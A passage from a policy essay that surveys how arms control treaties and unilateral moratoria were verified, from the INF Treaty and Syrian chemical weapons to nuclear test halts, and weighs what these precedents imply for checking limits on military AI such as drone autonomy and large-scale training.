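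Crews then burned, blew up or crushed the missiles and cut up the launchers over three years, while inspectors from the other side watched. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to a yearly quota, to check that no missiles or launchers had returned.

Destroying the existing missiles would have achieved little if the factories had kept making them. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left its gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant that belonged to Hercules, a private company that was subject to inspection because the US government had signed the treaty, although the company itself had not.

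Inspectors needed to watch Votkinsk because it still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed and that closely resembled the banned SS-20. A Soviet commander could in theory have kept an SS-20 in the field and called it an SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that experts developed detectors that could tell the missiles apart by their neutrons with little disruption to the bases. Inspectors could take the measurement from outside. This eased the trade-off between transparency and security because the measurement showed whether a missile was banned but revealed little about how its warheads worked.

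Even so, officials on both sides worried that inspectors would use their visits to study other weapons and factories. The treaty therefore ended all inspections in 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. From then on, each government relied on its own intelligence.

### The missile that ended it

The United States says Russia began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in the 2000s. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal by itself, but by his account the two together gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

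American intelligence detected this without any inspectors. The United States raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and later said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officials, but the United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container. Russia also made accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August.

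Detection failed to restore compliance partly because the United States couldn't prove its case publicly. Its evidence came from secret sources, and its right to inspect Russian bases had lapsed in 2001, so neutral governments had to choose between competing claims. NATO governments jointly endorsed the American finding only in December 2018, more than four years after the first public accusation.

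The bigger reason was that neither side stood to lose much. Vladimir Putin had complained as early as 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while its neighbours were free to build such missiles. American officials had the same complaint about China, which never joined and had built a large force of them. The United States could sanction the Russian firms involved, which it did in 2017, or develop similar missiles of its own. Its heaviest penalty was to leave, and that freed Russia to deploy openly what it had been denying. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. In terms of the inspection game, cheating was likely to be detected, but a state that was caught stood to lose little, and keeping the promise had become a greater disadvantage for both.

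### New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the host removed its nose cone and draped covers over the warheads. The inspectors checked the number of covered shapes against the number the host had declared, without learning anything about the warheads' design. Unlike under START I, inspectors did not live at the factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because permanent monitoring is expensive and the two governments trusted each other more by then.

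By the State Department's count, the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections under New START when the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia barred inspectors in August 2022. In January 2023 the State Department formally reported Russia as non-compliant for refusing inspections and not attending the treaty's joint commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine.

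Unlike the 9M729 missile violation, this breach was public, because a government can't refuse an inspection in secret. Russia had stopped bearing what CSET calls an installment cost, but the warning was ambiguous because both governments said they would stay within the limits. Satellites could still count silos and submarines, so the cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers remained fairly easy to check, but the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads became harder to check because satellites can't see how many warheads sit on a missile.

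The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, this left Moscow and Washington without arms control treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations on new ones for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents survive, but they don't limit arsenals. Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while. Kommersant reports that Washington showed no interest because it didn't want to cap its forces while China was building up.

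In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. Such a statement is almost impossible to break, so keeping it would prove very little.

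### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for 193 member states. Its inspectors work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 inspection arrangements in bilateral treaties. In treaties with many members, outside or purpose-built bodies carried out the inspections in nearly half of the arrangements. Mutual inspections would be unmanageable among 193 governments, and a neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as politics.

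Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under the OPCW's supervision. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023, when the United States finished eliminating its stockpile, the OPCW confirmed that all of it had been destroyed. But the confirmation covers only declared weapons, and a government that intends to cheat will leave some undeclared.

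Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve-gas attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration but could not establish everything that was missing, and in 2023 the OPCW still did not consider it accurate and complete.

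For such cases, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notice and which the host has no right to refuse. No member requested one in Syria. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to make such requests when a great power backs the suspect, as Russia backed Syria. They propose that a future AI inspectorate should start inspections automatically when its monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. This is sensible in theory, but a great power could presumably still protect an ally by disputing the monitoring results.

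In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The penalty evidently mattered little to Bashar al-Assad's government, which still had not accounted for its missing weapons when rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

The new government let inspectors into sites that Assad had kept closed. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, according to a statement by the OPCW's head in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The next month Syria added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).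 In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons whose destruction in Syria they had verified since 2014. In early November they identified what is probably equipment for making or using more chemical weapons.

The inspectors had been right to doubt the declaration, but the missing weapons turned up because the government changed, not because of those doubts or the lost vote.

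### Do states only sign what they already mean to do?

Most states keep most of their treaties. In the 1990s, the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that breaches usually come from vague wording or a lack of capacity, so other states seldom need to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that the high rate of compliance may be poor evidence of what treaties achieve, because states choose which ones to join and prefer those that require little. A state that plans to build 900 missiles can sign a treaty that allows 1,000 and comply fully without changing its plans.

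A treaty's depth is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. A deeper treaty can benefit both sides more, but each side also gains more by cheating while the other complies, so the treaty needs a heavier penalty to hold. A record of shallow treaties holding without penalties is therefore poor evidence that a deep one would hold without them.

New START gives some support to the view that arms treaties are shallow, requiring little that states would not have done anyway. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already below the limits of 1,550 and 700. The United States declared 1,800 and 882, so it had to cut. The INF Treaty is harder to call shallow, because the Soviet Union scrapped more than 600 SS-20s, modern missiles that it had spent a decade fielding. Mikhail Gorbachev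 may have wanted to be rid of them anyway, though, and we cannot observe what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaty.

Researchers have tried to make that comparison statistically by matching states that signed with similar states that did not. The best-known exchange is about currency rules. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2000 that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the Fund encouraged governments to sign only once they were ready to comply, and that much of the effect disappears after correcting for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched signatories with comparable non-signatories and still found an effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) corrected for governments' prior leanings and found that states which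 had ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But researchers can only correct for what they can measure or infer, and a government's private intentions are among the hardest things to measure.

The objection could also undermine any lesson about inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, reviews 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and finds that nearly 40% of all the treaties had no oversight. It uses "independent" loosely, since its examples include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which had no inspectors. If strict inspections cluster in the years when Moscow and Washington got on best, good relations may explain both the inspections and the compliance. Adding inspectors to an agreement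 between hostile governments might then do much less than the record of the 1990s suggests.

But Downs and his colleagues were asking whether treaties change behaviour, and it is easier to judge whether a promise should be believed. If states sign only what they already intend to do, a signature is decent evidence of their intentions, and the promise deserves belief as long as their interests stay the same. The INF Treaty held while both governments wanted it and failed when neither wanted it very much. Syria does not fit the claim that states sign only what they already intend to do, because Assad signed under threat of attack and plainly did not intend to give up all his chemical weapons. He still gave up 1,300 tonnes, and it is hard to believe that he would have done so otherwise.

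### What the inspectors could count

Under all of these treaties, inspectors had a physical object to examine and a number to compare with a declaration. Military AI also involves physical objects, but they are usually not the ones inspectors would need to check.

| Treaty | What inspectors checked | Nearest equivalent in military AI | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Missiles, launchers, neutrons from a warhead | Drones and their launchers | The drone looks the same whether a person or a program picks its targets |
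| New START | Warheads on one chosen missile | Copies of a targeting model | Anyone with access can make another copy |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Tonnes of declared chemicals | AI chips in data centres | The same chips serve civilian work |

Chips are the most promising of these, since they are physical and expensive and few companies make them. But as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it in a warhead does not have to judge its purpose. An inspector in a data centre would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the host could dispute that judgment. Chemical inspectors already face some of this problem with chlorine, an ordinary industrial product that the convention bans only as a weapon. OPCW investigators did not establish that Syria had used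 it as a weapon until after the attacks.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think that AI has no counterpart to the neutron detector. Treaty checks have relied on physical measurements that experts can validate against an objective standard, so Soviet and American physicists could read the same detector and get the same answer. Researchers have methods for working out what goes on inside an AI model, but experts do not yet generally accept the results as conclusive. Without such a measurement, an accusation about targeting software could easily end as the quarrel over the 9M729 did, with two governments making opposite claims.

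An AI inspectorate would also have trouble keeping its rules up to date and retaining its staff. The chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons haven't changed much, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. They also estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would probably lose many of its best people to the companies it inspected.

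Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee AI companies directly and work toward an international inspectorate later. The Hercules plant in Utah shows that a government can make a private firm admit inspectors, even from a rival state. But the Soviet officers there worked for a state that a breach would have harmed, not for the plant's customer.

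## Halts and bans without inspections

If a government or company announced a pause in its military AI work today, no inspectors would verify it. Governments have made similar announcements about nuclear tests, germ weapons, short-range nuclear warheads and anti-satellite missiles, and left others to find out for themselves whether they had stopped. Some of these halts have lasted for decades. Moscow openly broke one and secretly violated the ban on germ weapons for about seventeen years.

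### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Weapons designers in the 1950s relied on test explosions to develop new warheads. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The fallout frightened people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests before the talks, and the Soviet Union set off two more in early November, but then none of them tested for almost three years.

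Each side could check the others only with its own instruments. That summer, scientists from East and West had concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The governments argued over who would staff the posts and never built them.

The promise not to test nuclear weapons was loose. Eisenhower let his pledge expire at the end of 1959, saying the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

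On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. According to a secret American message in a nuclear archive run by the human rights group ICAAD, three acoustic stations had picked up the blast within twelve hours, and analysts had placed it near the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests over the next two months.

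The Soviet preparations had been much harder to see. Six days after the first explosion, American intelligence analysts wrote in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that they thought crews had been readying the test sites for many months and that the leadership had probably decided in late July to resume testing. President Kennedy resumed underground tests that September but, partly by choice, planned no atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union's. In an address to the nation that March, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said the Soviet tests had not by themselves brought superiority but had given Soviet laboratories a mass of data to build on. He said he had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

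Some people wanted to try another moratorium while keeping the American laboratories ready to resume. Kennedy replied that, in a free society, nobody could keep leading scientists concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. Any pause in research would have this problem, including one at an AI company. A party that really stops loses more people and momentum than one that secretly keeps its staff working on preparations to resume.

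Kennedy did not mention American experiments during the moratorium or preparations to resume testing. Thorn and Westervelt report in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran small experiments during the moratorium to study the safety of its warheads, and that some released a slight amount of nuclear energy. On 7 August 1961, three weeks before the Soviet announcement, Kennedy approved raising laboratory experiments to one ton. The next day his national security adviser asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of declassified papers, records both steps. Whether the laboratory work broke the moratorium depends on what counts as a test, which the three governments had not settled.

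Better detection would not have saved this moratorium, because Khrushchev himself announced that he was breaking it. His generals wanted to test, and he wanted to look strong in a crisis over Berlin. He risked the United States resuming tests too, but the intelligence analysts thought Soviet leaders had for months expected it to resume first anyway.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a permanent ban stalled over underground tests because instruments could not always tell a small test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, a number Burr and Montford trace to the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year.

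Kennedy then wrote to Khrushchev that the American negotiator had named only eight to ten visits, down from twelve to twenty, and that he had hoped Khrushchev would make a matching move. Khrushchev had offered two or three. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering three visits and the Americans were demanding seven. The talks stalled there, although Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

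Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 unexplained tremors and inspectors had chosen sites at random, three visits would have had about a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits about a 31% chance. Inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota would have made detection close to certain. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, defended a ban because he thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty.

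Khrushchev objected to any inspectors. He later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Like the British in the 1930s, he was hiding weakness, and an honest government may want to do the same.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal and became routine. China and France did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere. In 1974 France announced that it would stop, and the International Court of Justice treated that promise as legally binding.

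The United States and the Soviet Union permanently stopped atmospheric tests, but some of their underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, possibly in breach of the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over the leaks. Each could detect the other's leaks, but detection brought little penalty because both had leaked.

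### The Soviet halt that Washington did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing in the summer of 1985. It began on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that American forces still needed to test. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests.

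This time outsiders could check from closer by, because in 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near Semipalatinsk. A private group obtained access that governments had argued over for decades, perhaps because it could not use what it learned in a war.

The Soviet Union kept its promise to halt nuclear testing for almost nineteen months. It warned that it would resume after the first American test of 1987, and it did so that February. An outsider who believed the announcement would have been right, but only for as long as the Soviet Union was willing to fall behind while the United States kept testing.

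### The moratoria since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, the United States in 1992, and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, concluded in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories, but it cannot take effect until nine more of the states it names ratify it, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, the major powers' moratoria on testing remain voluntary, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection.

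The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it picked up all six tests that North Korea declared. He told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the network was designed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes. He said the threshold may fall further, but the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

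The current dispute falls in that gap. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test more than five years earlier, on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled it by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. China denied this. Floyd reported two very small tremors twelve seconds apart, far below the network's threshold, and said these data alone could not establish the cause. The Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026), and no other government had confirmed it by mid-February (PISM, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026).

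Liang also reports that in hard rock, like that at China's test site, decoupling reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The network's general detection threshold is far above that, although at known test sites, where seismologists can compare signals with records of earlier explosions, the network may detect a blast of a few tons or less. Tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield bombs, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help designers improve more advanced warheads. A state could therefore hide some tests, but the larger ones, which would teach it more, are harder to hide.

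Experts also disagree about what the promise covers. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says the five main nuclear powers all understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. But Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, says in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it allows very small chain reactions. If so, they could conduct such tests and sincerely deny breaking their promise.

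In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) notes that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by officials did not clarify what he meant. Kimball said that no state was openly violating the ban as of October 2026. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), a Russian envoy repeated in November that Moscow would respond in proportion to any American test.

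This threat of reciprocity probably does more than the treaty's legal status to keep the moratoria in place. The United States has carried out more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history, so it already has the most data. Experts cited in Losey (2025), *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up.

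### Germ weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that treating them as legitimate would help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973, and no foreign government had the right to check.

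The renunciation held, with one known exception. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed. The amount was small, but part of the president's own government had not carried out his order, and it took investigators with legal powers to discover this.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to its members but provided no inspectors. A government that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

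In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, but American scientists disagreed about the evidence for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the outbreak. That year an American-led team mapped where the victims had been and found that most lay in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

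Outsiders had strong physical evidence within about four years of the convention taking effect, but could not settle the question until a defector came forward and the government changed. The programme was hard to detect because, as Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. This is also one reason governments have never added inspections to the convention. Negotiators also disagreed over commercial secrets and export controls, and talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Wan and colleagues warn that military AI could end up the same way, with signed treaties and voluntary reports that nobody verifies.

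The Soviet programme also shows that one side's restraint gives the other no reason to reciprocate if the other cannot confirm it. The United States had stopped its own programme, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in 1991.

### The presidential initiatives of 1991 and 1992

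In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Because a treaty would have taken years, he announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992.

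By July 1992 the United States had already finished withdrawing these weapons from its overseas bases and ships, and Russia had gathered the Soviet ones from the other former republics. Neither side let the other count what it destroyed. People near a base could notice when the warheads and their guards left, but nobody outside Russia could confirm how many warheads it had dismantled.

American officials later accused Russia of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate. The accusation is plausible but hard to test, and outside estimates of Russia's stock of shorter-range warheads still range from about 1,000 to 2,000. Russia's changed interests may matter as much as the lack of inspections. Its conventional forces declined during the 1990s, which made short-range nuclear weapons more valuable to it than when Gorbachev made his promise. The United States no longer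 faced a Soviet army in central Europe, so it had little reason to want its own weapons back.

### A pledge that leaves debris

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the Earth to hit a satellite. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. By the end of 2023 more than thirty other countries had made the same pledge, but Russia and China had not.

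A breach would be almost impossible to hide, because radars around the world track debris for years. Private companies own some of those radars, so checking compliance would not depend on rival governments alone. In the three years after the announcement, no country destroyed a satellite with a missile.

The pledge also required little. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it is still free to develop anti-satellite missiles, deploy them and fire them at empty points in space. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of limit on behaviour for technologies that inspectors cannot easily examine. But even an outsider who believes the pledge learns almost nothing from it about American preparations for war in space.

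### Proving afterwards that a programme has ended

South Africa shows how a government can prove a halt that no outsiders observed. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989 and decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the highly enriched uranium. In July 1991 the country joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since 1977, when satellite images showed test shafts in the Kalahari desert, but de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until March 1993, after they had been dismantled.

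IAEA inspectors therefore could not watch the dismantling and had to reconstruct it. They first compared the amount of uranium South Africa had declared with how much its enrichment plant could have produced, which they estimated from the plant's old operating records. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors worked through years of daily records to resolve the difference. After de Klerk's speech they also interviewed staff, examined leftover bomb components and watched workers make the test shafts unusable. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

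South Africa had destroyed most of its design documents, which kept them from other would-be bomb makers but also removed evidence. The uranium accounts made up for much of this, because uranium in a melted-down ingot cannot also be in a hidden bomb. De Klerk's government also had good reasons to cooperate, since the Cold War was ending and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. If it had obstructed the inspectors as Iraq did, the same records would have convinced few people.

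An AI developer that claimed to have deleted a targeting model could show its records and let inspectors interview its engineers. But inspectors could not detect a hidden copy by looking for missing material, as they can with uranium accounts, because copying a model leaves the original intact.

### Which promises held

The halts that lasted mostly covered visible acts, gave up little of value, or had rivals that stopped as well.

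| Promise | Visible breach? | Value of cheating | Did rivals stop too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes, except small underground tests | High | Yes | Moscow ended it openly after almost three years |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | Fairly high | No | Moscow kept it for nineteen months |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Low for the tests that can be hidden | Yes | No open breach by the five main powers; accusations unresolved |
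| US renunciation of germ weapons, 1969 | No | Low | No, as it turned out | Held, apart from the CIA's toxin |
| Soviet promise under the 1972 convention | No | High, in Moscow's view | Yes | Moscow broke it in secret |
| Short-range nuclear cuts, 1991–92 | Partly | Low for Washington, rising for Moscow | Yes | Mostly carried out; Russian part in doubt |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | Low | Some states | No known breach |

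The germ weapons cases count against relying on any one of these features. The American renunciation held although nobody could see a breach and the main rival was expanding its programme. The Soviet promise failed although the United States had stopped. The 1958 moratorium failed although rivals had joined and could detect an atmospheric test within hours. The value of cheating explains these cases best, and visibility mostly affected how soon outsiders found out about breaches.

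This reasoning is partly circular, because a historian who knows that a state kept its promise is likely to conclude that it had little to gain by breaking it. Washington and Moscow judged the value of the same germ weapons very differently, and an outsider in 1972 could not have inferred the Soviet judgement from the technology. The table may also overstate compliance, since an undiscovered breach would count as a promise kept.

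Even so, the comparison is discouraging for a pause in developing military AI. Many governments expect the technology to be valuable, and the work, like growing bacteria in a fermenter, is harder to detect from outside than a nuclear explosion. An announced pause would be easier to believe if it covered only acts that others could see, as the 1963 treaty did, but research could then continue out of sight, just as nuclear testing continued underground.

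## Technical studies of whether limits on AI can be checked

How much military AI work could continue undetected depends partly on what engineers can measure. They have studied how to check limits on what a weapon may do by itself and on the large-scale training and use of AI models. These problems have little in common, because targeting software can fit on a chip inside a drone, while the largest models need buildings full of chips.

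### Autonomy in a weapon

Two drones may have identical parts and differ only in their software, perhaps by one line in a settings file. Both can find a vehicle and draw a box around it on an operator's screen, but only one waits for the operator to press a button before attacking.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. A state would prove that a person had decided on each attack, rather than prove that its weapons could never attack without one. The weapon system would record what the operator saw and did. The state would keep the recording and send a treaty body its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one frame of the video would produce a different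 hash, but nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. If another government challenged a particular attack, the state would release the recording, and the treaty body would compute the hash again and check whether the two matched.

Suppose a drone hits a depot at 14:05 on 3 June and the depot's owner challenges the attack. If the attacker deposited a string for that time, it must produce the matching recording. If it did not, it has either broken the record-keeping rule or must deny that the drone was its own, which may be easy if the drone is cheap and widely sold.

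A matching string proves that nobody has edited the recording since the deposit, but not that the recording was genuine to begin with. A rule requiring deposits within minutes would leave little time to stage a false one. The recording also proves only that somebody pressed a button. An operator who approves 40 targets in an hour may barely look at them, though the recording would at least show that each got about 90 seconds. A state could keep a fully autonomous mode in reserve for a big war without leaving any trace in the records, so the scheme works much better for promises about use than for promises about development.

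The scheme needs almost no access, since no inspector enters a base and the state releases only what others challenge. But a released recording shows how well the drone's sensors work, and a government at war might refuse to release it. Hashing is old and routine, but no treaty limits autonomous weapons, so rival armies have never tried the rest of the scheme on each other.

Mittelsteadt's 2021 report for CSET examines how to check the weapon itself, to establish whether it contains any AI and what that AI could command. He mainly proposes marking off "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as the code that releases a weapon. Inspectors would read only that code. If nothing in the zone takes orders from an AI program, the weapon complies. The owner can keep its navigation and sensor software secret, which makes inspection much less of a security risk. However,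 a firing command may arrive by radio, and inspectors may not be able to tell from the drone's code whether a person or another program sent it. If a person did send it, the code would not show how far they were simply accepting a program's suggestion.

Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace which parts of the weapon they connect to. Finding no AI chip near the trigger would be somewhat reassuring, but a small model can run on an ordinary processor. Finding one would be weak evidence of a violation, because many permitted drones need AI chips to navigate.

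Inspectors could check a random sample of weapons rather than all of them. If 100 of an army's 1,000 drones carried forbidden software, checking 30 at random would find at least one of them about 96% of the time. But the army could change the software before or after the visit. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes making the approved code hard to alter and keeping a hash of it, so that later inspectors can tell whether it has changed. He also suggests fixing a sensor to the weapon to pick up the faint radio emissions electronics give off when running code. An unusual pattern could mean that someone had changed the program. But the army would have to accept a foreign device on its weapons in the field, and the device might reveal when and how the army used them.

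He gives no timetable and says that others still need to find out whether these mechanisms would work technically and in real operations. Currently, a government that promised to keep a person in control of its drones could offer sealed records and partial inspections, but nothing equivalent to the neutron reading used to tell two Soviet missiles apart.

### Six ways to watch large-scale computing

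Large AI models are easier to monitor because they need so much hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme, drawing on 18 expert interviews. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been formally peer reviewed. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. This includes a halt to developing a leading model, and limits on such models when they are specialised for military use. But the researchers concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and a drone's vision software would probably fall far below their threshold.

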